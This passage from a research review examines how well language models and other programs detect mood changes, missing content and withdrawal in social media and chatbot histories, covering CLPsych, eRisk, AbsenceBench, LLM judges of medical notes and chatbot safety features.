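The agreement columns show percentages of the posts that at least one annotator gave the label. Agreement on switches was poor. The only native English speaker marked almost twice as many switches as either colleague, often because they noticed very subtle changes. Some of the system's false alarms may therefore be real changes that two annotators missed.

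Precision is the share of a program's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The main score, macro-F1, is the average of F1 over the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A program that labelled every post "neither" would be right about 84% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.305. The best system scored 0.58. It missed nearly three-quarters of the posts that were part of a switch, and it was wrong about 60% of the posts it labelled as switches.

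Scoring each post separately is strict, because a program that finds a change one post late gets both a miss and a false alarm. Tsakalidis and colleagues therefore also measured how much the predicted stretches of posts overlapped with the real ones. The best system scored between 0.40 and 0.45 out of 1.

This system read posts in sequence, but a similar program that read each post alone still reached a macro-F1 of 0.53. Single posts evidently contain much of the information this task requires, but they can't contain much of the information needed to detect absence.

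The system's errors are also a concern for detecting risk. Most people on TalkLife write about their problems, so the system learned to treat a negative tone as normal and flagged switches mainly when a post was cheerful. It missed most switches in which the posts expressed no joy or optimism, which would include many turns for the worse. The peaks of escalations it found were more likely than those it missed to contain explicit phrases such as "kill myself".

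### The CLPsych shared tasks

In 2022, the CLPsych workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology ran a shared task, a competition in which teams test programs on the same data. Teams had to find moments of change in 255 Reddit timelines, most about two months long, and use the results to help judge each person's suicide risk. A program that always answered "neither" scored 0.28. For the largest group of timelines, Tsakalidis, Chim and colleagues considered only periods in which between 17% and 82% of a user's posts were in mental health forums. This made annotation practical, but it left out people like Nora, who rarely discuss their mental health.

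*Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition of the task, in which programs identify helpful and harmful states of mind in each post, find moments of change, and summarise how the person changed. Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), whose entry came fourth at finding moments of change, report these scores in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*.

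| System | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Small language model (Llama 3.1 8B) with instructions but no examples | 0.27 |
| Fixed rule applied to a language model's labels for each post | 0.37 |
| TempoFormer, a model trained for this kind of task | 0.57 |
| Fourth-placed team | 0.57 |

The test set had only ten users, so small differences in scores mean little. It also differs from the TalkLife data, so these scores can't show whether programs have improved since 2022.

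The fourth-placed team had several language models label each post, then used simpler classifiers to compare the labels of neighbouring posts. Its F1 for escalations rose from 0.59 to 0.71 when the team widened the comparison and included posts written after the one being classified. A live system would have to wait for those later posts, which would never arrive if the person stopped writing.

In another experiment, Ziaei Bideh and colleagues had a language model summarise each post and then write an account of the person's changes from those summaries. This account was less consistent with the human-written one than the account the model wrote from the full posts. They think the summaries lost details needed to follow change from post to post. Chatbots that store only summaries of past sessions may well have the same problem.

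### Monitoring how often someone writes

Annotating a person's entire history is expensive, so researchers need a way to choose promising periods. Hills, Tsakalidis and colleagues (2023) tested several in *Creation and evaluation of timelines for longitudinal user posts*. Their main method, Bayesian online change-point detection, ignores what people write and uses only the number of posts per day. It can therefore register a person going quiet. It works as follows:

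1. Assume that daily posts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at random at an average rate, λ.
2. Start with a rough guess about λ, in the form of a Gamma distribution with mean α₀ ÷ β₀. After n days and S posts, the estimate becomes (α₀ + S) ÷ (β₀ + n).
3. Each day, consider every possible date for the most recent change. Each date gives a different estimate of λ, because posts from before the change no longer count.
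4. Give more weight to the dates whose estimates best predicted that day's posts. The calculation also includes a prior chance of a change on any given day, 1 ÷ h₀.
5. At the end, choose the most probable set of change dates.

For a silence of k days, the model's prediction is simple:

chance of k silent days = (β ÷ (β + k))^α, where α = α₀ + S and β = β₀ + n

Suppose we count Nora's sessions as posts, and that she had 40 in 61 days before stopping completely. With Hills and colleagues' looser settings (α₀ = 1, β₀ = 1, h₀ = 10), the chance of a silent week would be (62 ÷ 69)^41, or 1.2%, if nothing had changed. If a new period had begun when she stopped, only the initial guess would apply, and the chance would be 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%. A silent week is therefore ten times as likely if there was a change. The prior odds were nine to one against a change, so after a week the method would slightly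 favour one. With the stricter settings (α₀ = 0.01, β₀ = 10, h₀ = 1,000), it would take two weeks to favour a change.

But in the original example, Nora keeps writing at the same pace, so this method would find nothing.

Hills and colleagues counted a date chosen by a method as correct if it fell within five days of a moment of change that annotators had marked. They also gave each method a density score from 0 to 1 for how well it located periods with frequent mood changes.

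| Method | TalkLife precision | TalkLife recall | TalkLife density score | Reddit precision | Reddit recall | Reddit density score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection, stricter settings | 68% | 49% | 0.92 | 81% | 5% | 0.22 |
| Change-point detection, looser settings | 61% | 54% | 0.67 | 71% | 11% | 0.76 |
| Unusually long silences only | 37% | 3% | 0.05 | 70% | 1% | 0.06 |
| Phrases linked to suicide risk | 73% | 43% | 0.51 | 70% | 63% | 0.76 |
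| One random day | 57% | 1% | 0.01 | 56% | 1% | 0.05 |

Change-point detection did well at finding periods rich in moments of change on TalkLife, but the researchers had used its stricter version to select the TalkLife timelines. They added the Reddit data, which other researchers had chosen by hand, as a fairer test. On that data, the stricter version missed 95% of the moments of change. Its precision on TalkLife is also less impressive than it looks, because a random day within an annotated timeline was close to a moment of change 57% of the time.

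Looking only for silences of at least two weeks was among the worst methods. This doesn't show that silence is harmless, because a method could gain almost nothing in this test by finding somebody who had stopped writing. Annotators could mark a change of mood only in a post, and every TalkLife timeline had to contain at least ten posts in about two weeks.

### Language models and the rule about topics

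In *LiFT*, Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on TalkLife, giving them instructions and up to three worked examples. Their average macro-F1 was between 0.13 and 0.19, depending on the number of examples, which is lower than always answering "neither" would have scored.

LiFT is a method of further training models for tasks that involve change over time. Training starts with short counselling dialogues, in which the model judges whether a client is moving towards changing a habit. It then moves to Twitter discussions of rumours, in which opinion may reverse, and ends with mood on TalkLife. LiFT also gives the model each post's place in the sequence, and in part of the training the model must predict the right label from the earlier posts alone.

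After this training, average scores rose to between 0.27 and 0.32 on TalkLife. On Reddit mood timelines, which the models had not seen in training, they rose from 0.20–0.25 to 0.29–0.36. Further experiments on one model suggest it had learned to use the order of events. Replacing its internal representation of the history with one from a shuffled history harmed its predictions more than the same change harmed the original model's.

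Even so, the best LiFT score on TalkLife was 0.38, well below the 0.58 that a much smaller specialised system reached in 2022, although the two studies divided the data differently. Because the data are sensitive, Ali and colleagues used only models they could run on their own secure computers, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The models behind the leading commercial chatbots are more capable and might do much better.

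The instructions for the TalkLife task include the rule "Topic changes alone do not imply mood change." This rule is sensible because somebody who writes about an exam on Monday and their dog on Tuesday may be in the same mood on both days. Without it, a model might flag every change of topic.

Under this rule, however, Nora's move from music to sleep counts as no change if she sounds the same. Contraction is made up of many such moves, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would never flag it. The model's score wouldn't suffer, because the annotators had no label for a narrowing range of subjects. Better scores on this task therefore wouldn't be evidence that a model had become better at detecting contraction.

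The LiFT software also limits what a model can compare, because it drops the oldest posts first when a history is too long for the input. Recent posts probably matter most for detecting a change of mood, but the oldest may be the only record of the person's baseline.

### Early detection in eRisk

The eRisk competitions score programs on speed as well as accuracy. In the early-detection tasks, programs receive a person's writings one at a time and must decide after each one whether to raise an alarm. One score, the early risk detection error (ERDE), averages a penalty over all the people in the test, so a lower score is better.

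| Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|
| No alarm for a person who is not depressed | 0 |
| False alarm | Usually the share of people in the data who are depressed |
| No alarm for a depressed person | 1 |
| Correct alarm after k writings | 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − o)) |

Here o is a soft deadline, usually 5 or 50 writings. With a deadline of 5, the penalty for a correct alarm is 0.05 after two writings, 0.5 after five and 0.99 after ten, which is almost the same as the penalty for a miss.

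This makes sense if depression is visible from the start, but it penalises any method that needs a baseline. At six messages per session, Nora writes about 240 messages in her early period, before anything has changed. Even with a deadline of 50 messages, a program that noticed the change immediately would be penalised as heavily as one that missed it.

*DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (Miyaguchi, Guecha and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a new task that supplied whole discussions, including other people's comments. The data covered about 2,700 users, of whom 297 counted as depressed. Both programs entered had a recall of 100% and a precision of 11%, which is what a program would get by flagging everyone. Their ERDE was 0.12 with a deadline of 5 and 0.10 with a deadline of 50. If the penalty for a false alarm is 0.11, the share of depressed users, a program that never raised an alarm would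 score about 0.11. A program that flags everybody can therefore get nearly the same ERDE as one that flags nobody.

More text didn't help these programs either. The better one also ranked users by risk, and its top ten included nine depressed users after one writing but none after 100. It gave the newest posts up to ten times as much weight as the oldest, which is a poor way to preserve a baseline, but the drop is so steep that a technical fault seems possible.

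A pilot task in the same competition was closer to a chatbot conversation. The organisers built 12 simulated people from real users' writings, and teams had to estimate how depressed each one was by talking to them. Miyaguchi and colleagues had language models talk to them for up to about 20 turns without asking directly about depression. Their best entry, which came second, put half of the simulated people in the right severity category but scored only 0.27 out of 1 for identifying their main symptoms.

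The symptoms included loss of pleasure and loss of interest in other people, which might appear in a history only as things the person doesn't mention. A chatbot that asks about someone's weekend may get an explicit answer. But each conversation started with no record of earlier ones, so the task didn't test whether a model would notice that a person's answers had changed.

### Changes over months

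In *Using language in social media posts to study the network dynamics of depression longitudinally*, Kelley and Gillan (2022) studied a year of tweets from 946 people. They counted nine features of language, including "I" words, negative emotion and swearing. Eight of the nine were associated with how depressed people currently were.

Kelley and Gillan compared tweets from inside and outside a depressive episode for 286 people who reported having one during the year. For each person, they built a network showing how strongly the nine features rose and fell together from day to day, for example whether days with more "I" words also had more anger. The connections between features were slightly but significantly stronger during episodes, although no feature's average level differed significantly.

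This is more evidence that a marker can distinguish depressed people from others without changing much when one person becomes depressed. The finding about connections is less certain. Episodes averaged 81 days, compared with 172 days for the rest of the year, and the strongest connections appeared in episodes shorter than 30 days. Kelley and Gillan adjusted for length, but the relationship between length and connection strength was not linear, so the adjustment may not have removed all of the effect of length. Participants also had to remember when their episodes began and ended.

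*Detecting and tracking depression through temporal topic modeling of tweets* (2024) has a design closer to what a study of contraction would need, because it tracks the topics people write about. It covered tweets by 229 Twitter users who had announced a diagnosis of depression and given its date, from the 90 days before and after that date. The same design could show whether people's range of topics narrows before a diagnosis. However, people who publicly announce a diagnosis are unlikely to be the ones who have gone quiet about their lives.

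Averages can also hide individual patterns. *Temporal Arcs of Mental Health* (Biester, Pennebaker and Mihalcea, 2023) grouped Reddit users by how signs of depression rose and fell over a year, and found four common patterns that the overall average did not reveal. A program built on the assumption that everyone gets worse in winter would be wrong about many of these users.

### From public posts to private chats

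Of these methods, change-point detection would transfer most easily to chatbots because it needs only dates. Its settings would need adjusting, as the difference between TalkLife and Reddit shows. Gaps in chatbot use also have more ordinary explanations than gaps on a support network.

Mood detection would probably transfer less well, because people go to TalkLife to say how they feel, whereas many of Nora's messages would be requests for help with a task. A new version of the chatbot could also change how emotional her messages sound. She does write enough text, with about 54 messages a fortnight compared with 37 posts in the average TalkLife timeline.

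Changes of mood would probably be rarer in chats too. In the TalkLife data, about 5% of posts are part of a switch, and 40% of the best system's switch flags are correct. If switches were ten times rarer and the system otherwise performed the same, about 6% of its flags would be correct.

None of the annotated timelines has labels for absence or contraction, so there are no results to transfer. Researchers could add them, but the TalkLife timelines cover only two weeks, and the two-month Reddit timelines average 24 posts. Using half of those posts as the baseline would leave an average of 12, fewer than the 14 needed to detect that a person has stopped writing about a subject that once took up a fifth of their posts.

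## Why do language models miss what is not there?

Without labelled histories, the closest evidence comes from simpler tasks in which researchers remove something from a text and ask a language model what is missing. Models are much worse at this than at spotting something extra. Newer models do well on a related task when they can reason first. A partial remedy developed for medical notes might also work on conversation histories.

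### Missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models a complete text and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to code). The 4,302 tests averaged only about 5,000 tokens each. A simple program could get every answer right by comparing the two copies.

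The researchers scored the answers with F1, the same combination of precision and recall used for moments of change. Recall alone would be misleading, because a model that repeated an entire 100-line poem would get perfect recall on its ten missing lines. Only 10% of its answer would be correct, so its F1 would be 18%.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
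| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

The best average was 71.2%. Mixtral came last, but it has a perfect score at the same length on the "needle in a haystack" test, where a model must find an out-of-place sentence in a long text.

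To compare omissions with additions, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into the poems and code at the same rate as they had earlier removed lines. The three models they tested scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a sentence about wizards stands out in an old poem even to a reader who has never seen the original, while nobody could identify a missing line without checking the original.

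Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. Fu and colleagues suggest that a few scattered gaps are harder to handle than long missing stretches. Some of the effect may come from how F1 is calculated. A model that finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly lists five others has an F1 of 84% if 50 lines are missing, but 57% if only five are. Either way, this is a bad sign for detecting absence in a conversation history, where the change that matters may be the loss of one friend among dozens of people and activities.

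### Nothing to attend to

Fu and colleagues think the cause is attention, the mechanism that language models of this type use to combine information from different parts of a text. The model represents its current position with a list of numbers called a query, q, and each token in the text with another list called a key, k. It then calculates how much weight to give each token. Leaving out a scaling constant, the formula is:

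weight on token i = exp(q · kᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

A token whose key matches the query well gets a large share of the attention weight. A deleted line has no tokens in the shortened copy, so it has no keys there and no term in the sum.

If this explanation is right, putting something in the gap should help. Fu and colleagues replaced each deleted line with a marker reading "missing line". Average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of ten underscores helped almost as much.

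This result fits the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are. The deleted line also has keys in the complete copy, so a model could take each line of the original and look for its match. Some models may do something similar when they reason. Reasoning models often wrote several times more text than the document contained, and Fu and colleagues suspected that they were reconstructing it. Reasoning improved scores by only 7.9% for the two models tested with and without it.

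Attention can also register some absences. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a feature inside a model that switches off when the word "twitter" appears. This happens because attention weights must add up to one, and "twitter" draws weight away from another token. When the feature is active, it therefore partly encodes the absence of "twitter". But the feature is tied to that one word, so it would not help a model detect that something unspecified is missing.

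### Newer models

The AbsenceBench scores are from 2025, and current models may do better. The ranking on the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, has versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the top four places, so it doesn't show whether current models have improved.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a related weakness in GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, both newer than any model in AbsenceBench. In one task, a model saw 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fit the rule.

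| Model | F1 when judging each word | F1 when listing | F1 when listing, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

With reasoning, the models could apply the rule to each word before answering, and the gap almost disappeared. The gap was harder to close when no simple rule could generate the answer. When the models had to write a set of tests for a computer program from a prose description, reasoning raised Opus 4.8's F1 from 0.65 to 0.86 but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

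Chen and colleagues also had models review word lists that contained a planted mistake. Models flagged lists with an extra word 30 percentage points more often than correct lists, but lists with a missing word only 9 points more often, which could be chance. A reviewer can question a word that is on the list, but it can notice a missing word only by thinking of that word itself.

### Missing facts in medical notes

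AbsenceBench gives the model a word-for-word original to compare against. Medical notes are a harder and more realistic case, because a note summarises a conversation in different words and may reasonably leave things out. Many clinics now use AI scribes that listen to consultations and draft the notes. An LLM judge may then check each draft against the transcript.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges can detect omissions. They listed the facts established in each transcript and corrected a note until it contained all of them. Then they made flawed copies and tested the judges on 293 with one fact removed and 202 with one added or altered.

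Their main measure, paired discrimination, compares the judge's scores for a flawed note and its correct version:

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

Across eight versions of the judge, paired discrimination was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. As with AUC, 0.5 is no better than guessing. The versions differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

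In practice, a judge is given only one version of a note, which makes omissions harder to detect. When Fox and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness, the judge flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Rewording the instructions, combining several answers and using a program to improve the prompt did not produce a usable detector.

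These judges did poorly partly because they couldn't reason before answering. With reasoning, one judge's paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but it improved on added and altered facts too, so the difference between the two kinds of error didn't shrink. A judge from Google's Gemini family detected about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms, though it too was much better at detecting additions.

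People may not share this tendency to miss omissions more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. The physicians had no source document to check against, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

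### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues found that judges did better when they turned the open question "is anything missing?" into a series of presence checks. A presence check is a question about whether one named item appears in a text, such as "does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?" The researchers tested two versions of this method.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
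|---|---|---|
| Method | One step lists facts from the transcript without seeing the note; later steps grade their importance and check each one | The model lists the facts, checks each one and gives the note a score out of 10 |
| When it flags a note | A critical fact is absent | The score is below 10 in at least two of three runs |
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
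| What the user receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

The single prompt caught more omissions but raised more false alarms, and both versions missed most of the flawed notes.

Most of the improvement came from checking facts separately. An ordinary judge that was given the list of facts but still asked for one overall score achieved only about a third of the gain. An average also hides a single loss. Notes with an omission contained 92.9% of the listed facts on average, compared with 95.3% for complete notes, because one missing fact in about 38 barely changes the average. An overall "wellbeing score" for Nora could hide the loss of Ines in the same way.

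Both methods nearly always failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, the examination section might omit a finding that the diagnosis mentions. Of the 57 such cases, the separate steps caught none and the single prompt caught four.

Performance also changed on real notes from commercial scribes, where the separate steps flagged 52% of notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22% of notes in which reviewers had confirmed no error. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Real notes leave out many things, so a threshold set on nearly perfect notes is far too sensitive for them. After Fox and colleagues adjusted the single prompt's threshold, it flagged 32% of the notes with omissions and 5% of the others.

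The researchers designed the method with separate steps themselves, and Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. Fox was also the physician who reviewed ten notes on which that method and an ordinary judge disagreed. Fox did not know which system had given which verdict, and sided with the new method every time. The team has published its test cases and prompts, so other researchers can check the results.

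Independent support for starting from the source text is still limited. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which uses a different method to trace facts from a source into its summary, achieved an AUC between 0.75 and 0.82. The test used only 68 matched pairs, after the researchers excluded 12 with construction errors.

### Narrow instructions

A model can also leave out something plainly in its input because the user asked about something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule (a lump) and a separate, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung. Four models almost always mentioned the dangerous finding when asked to report everything significant. When asked to assess the nodule in detail, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude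 Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

More capable models did not always do better. On a subset of 24 scenarios, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding when asked about the nodule, although only nine of its answers were usable for that comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely mentioned it, while Claude Opus 4.8 usually did, even when the instructions forbade it. The scenarios came from templates, and language models graded the answers, so the exact rates may not apply to real radiology reports.

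Shin then gave a second model each scenario, GPT-4o mini's narrow report, and an open instruction to look for critical omissions. The second model found all 24 missing findings and raised false alerts on three of the 24 scenarios that had no second hazard.

This seems to contradict Fox and colleagues, whose judges did badly with open questions. The results probably differ because Shin's scenarios were short and contained one life-threatening finding, whereas a consultation contains dozens of facts, many of them routine. Nora's history is more like the consultation, since no single message in it is alarming. A second reviewer with an open instruction might therefore catch a suicidal remark that a chatbot had ignored while editing a cover letter, but miss that Ines had disappeared from Nora's messages.

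### What clients leave unsaid

Therapists also sometimes have to interpret silence. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies ruptures, moments when the relationship between a therapist and a client becomes strained. Some clients complain openly, while others withdraw by giving very short answers, changing the subject or agreeing without meaning it. The researchers adapted 21 short scenarios from a manual for recognising ruptures, replacing the therapist with a chatbot. They compared 22 clinicians and trainees with recent versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

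The models chose the manual's exact label in 90–100% of scenarios, depending on the model, while the clinicians chose it in only 56% of their answers. Each scenario was a textbook example of its label, and clinicians who knew the manual well agreed with it more often, so the gap doesn't show that the models understood the clients better. The models usually quoted an explicit phrase and matched it to a category. The clinicians combined several clues from across the conversation, including what the client had left unsaid, and were more willing to say they were unsure.

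One clinician said of a client who gave minimal answers that "if they're used to giving short answers, then that's kind of the norm". The scenarios were only about five turns long, so they did not provide a baseline for how the client usually talked. A conversation history could, but Lee, Zhong and colleagues did not test whether models would use it.

### Enumeration in a conversation history

All the tests of omissions give the model a source that shows what should be in the text. A conversation history has no complete version to compare with, and nobody has a list of what Nora ought to mention this month. Her early sessions can partly take the place of a source. The method that Fox and colleagues tested might then work like this:

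1. A model reads each early session and lists the people, activities and plans that Nora mentions. It doesn't see the later sessions, so it can't choose items because they have disappeared.
2. The model merges different names for the same thing, such as "Ines" and "my friend from the band".
3. For each recent session, a model checks whether each item appears and, if it does, quotes the words that mention it.
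4. An ordinary program confirms that the quotations are real and counts the mentions.

With some invented details, the result for Nora might look like this. The last column assumes, as before, that sessions are independent.

| Item | Early sessions that mention it | Recent sessions that mention it | Chance of so few recent mentions if her habits had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 12 of 40 | 0 of 15 | 0.5% |
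| Band rehearsals | 10 of 40 | 1 of 15 | 8% |
| Her boss | 8 of 40 | 2 of 15 | 40% |
| A cousin's wedding | 1 of 40 | 0 of 15 | 68% |
| How the concert went | Expected after she mentioned the date | 0 of 15 | Cannot be calculated |

The counts are necessary because a program that tracked so many items and flagged every missing one would flag almost everyone. Fox and colleagues saw the same problem in a simple method that checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of complete notes.

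The quotations matter because one wrong "yes" could hide a complete absence. If a model wrongly reported Ines as present in 1% of checks, it would have a 14% chance of making that mistake at least once in fifteen sessions. A program can easily reject an invented quotation, but not a real one about a different Ines.

Listing is probably the weakest step. "Every person Nora names" is close to a rule that a model can apply message by message, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning would help. "Everything a friend would expect to hear about next" gives the model no such rule. It might list "how the concert went" but could easily overlook a medical appointment or job interview that deserved the same follow-up.

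Someone also has to decide which losses matter. Fox and colleagues found that two models agreed on the importance of medical facts barely more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With written criteria, a different pair of models reached 0.66. Such criteria are easier to write for medical facts than for friendships. How often Nora mentions someone is only a rough guide to how much that person matters to her, because she may write about her boss every week and her closest friend once a month.

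A name can keep appearing in a conversation history after contact ends, much as a fact can survive elsewhere in a medical note. If Nora writes "Ines would have laughed at this", a presence check will correctly find Ines, even if the two no longer see each other. The check would have to determine whether Nora describes any recent contact with Ines, which is harder than finding her name.

Even perfect checks would establish only what Nora did not write. A medical note is supposed to contain the important facts, so leaving one out is an error in itself, but Nora has no duty to tell a chatbot about her friends. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether models recognise this kind of limit. They asked, for example, whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The correct answer was "no" if the phrase was missing from the official list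 of all titles, but "unknown" if it was missing from the top 20 search results.

Models from three families often answered "no" in both cases, particularly when the text only implied that the record was incomplete. Changing the instructions tended to replace one type of mistake with the other. With a chatbot history, a model that treats a missing mention as a "no" would turn "Nora has not mentioned Ines in fifteen sessions" into "Nora no longer sees Ines".

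Enumeration suits absence best. The same counts could help to measure contraction, since they show how many people and activities remain, but not flattening.

None of these studies used one person's conversation history, so the error rates for medical notes can't predict how well the method would work for Nora. Researchers would need to measure how completely a model can list the people in forty sessions, how often it confuses them, and how many users with no real change it would flag. They could start with tests of chatbot memory. They would also need to test models that have not been told to look for absences, because Nora's chatbot usually has a narrower task, such as suggesting what to do when she is awake at four in the morning.

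## What do chatbot safety systems and studies of real conversations look for?

Nearly all chatbot companies and researchers define a warning sign as something the user or the chatbot has written. A few define dependence in a way that comes close to contraction, but they rely on users to describe it.

### Harm without an unsafe message

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) argues that a user's mental health can deteriorate even if the chatbot never writes anything unsafe. It lists compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people, and a narrowing focus on the relationship with the chatbot, any of which may come before a more obvious breakdown.

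Morrin and colleagues mainly criticise the timing of safety tests. Harmful exchanges often run to hundreds of messages over days or weeks, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. Yet most tests score a single reply or the end of a short script, and newer ones tend to stop after five turns. They compare this to an alcohol programme aimed only at people who already have jaundice, and want researchers to measure how risk develops in both the conversation and the person.

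| Where to measure | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The conversation | When worrying cues first appear, how they build up, whether anyone repairs contradictions, and when the chatbot offers help |
| The person, soon afterwards | Certainty, openness to counterevidence, agitation, the urge to continue, sleep that night and later behaviour |
| Health records, with consent | Hospital admissions, changes of medication and self-harm |

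The list contains no specific measure of withdrawal, although "later behaviour" could include it. The proposed unit of evaluation is one whole dialogue, but Nora's change is spread over 55. An evaluator who read any one of her later sessions in full would find a tired person asking about sleep. Morrin and colleagues recommend checking short tests against longer, realistic sequences, and researchers could extend that idea to a full history.

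They look beyond the transcript because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who "say the least". This reasoning applies directly to silence, but a psychiatrist can at least see that a quiet patient is in the room and ask another question. The remark about quiet patients is a clinical observation, not a measured rate, so it doesn't show that people who write less are generally in more danger.

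The same caution applies to the whole article, because it is an opinion piece whose evidence on withdrawal comes from clinical experience, press reports and other people's surveys. It doesn't estimate how many users withdraw or how often withdrawal precedes a crisis.

### Safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI described its safety summaries, which are temporary notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to later ones. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

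OpenAI hasn't published the exact rule that triggers a note. In its typical case, a user shows subtle signs of harmful intent in one conversation and later makes a related request in another. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier context matters and how long ChatGPT should consider it. The notes last for "a limited time", which OpenAI doesn't specify.

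The company reports these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response, in internal tests built around difficult cases:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations | 39% | 52% |

The figures for several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. They are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting rates and doesn't specify whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. If ChatGPT had responded safely in half of the self-harm cases before, a 39% gain would raise that to about 70% if relative, or 89% if in percentage points.

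OpenAI also scored the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Both scores rate what a note contains, so a note could do well on both and still leave out something important, an error that LLM judges often miss.

Safety summaries carry forward what users said. If Nora had written in April that she wanted to die, a note could lead ChatGPT to answer a question about sleeping pills more carefully in May. But her actual history contains no explicit cue for a note to carry forward.

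A note could in principle record that Nora no longer mentions her friends, but the model writing it would first need to know how often she used to mention them. OpenAI designed the notes not to serve as general long-term memory. Keeping them few and temporary protects users' privacy but makes them poorly suited to storing that baseline.

OpenAI has also worked on emotional reliance, meaning dependence on the chatbot for emotional support. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance and compared the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. This comparison can show whether one version handles reliance better, but not whether a particular user has withdrawn from other people.

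### Parental alerts

Even explicit cues do not always lead to a warning. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, can notify parents in some high-risk situations if they have linked to their teenager's account. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute updated its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* in October 2026. The assessment reports on more than 4,000 prompts that testers ran before and after the launch.

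The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and received no alerts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversation on sensitive topics. The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on what has accumulated in an account, not on how serious a message is.

That is a reasonable guess, but the test was small. If each new account counts as one trial, no alerts from 13 accounts is compatible with a true alert rate of up to about 21%. The older accounts also contained more sensitive messages, so they had more chances to trigger an alert even if the system judged each message separately.

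If the institute is right, OpenAI already has a system that uses weeks of history, as any detector of absence would need to. But adding up sensitive messages doesn't compare a person with their own baseline. A teenager who used to write about football and friends, and now asks only for help with homework, would add nothing to the total. A company that can't reliably alert parents to an explicit statement about suicide also has a more urgent problem than detecting absence.

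### What researchers label in real conversations

Researchers who study chat logs can look for subtler signs than a company would want to act on. Three large studies used language models to label real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat histories of people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support.

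| | Moore and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues | Stamatis and colleagues |
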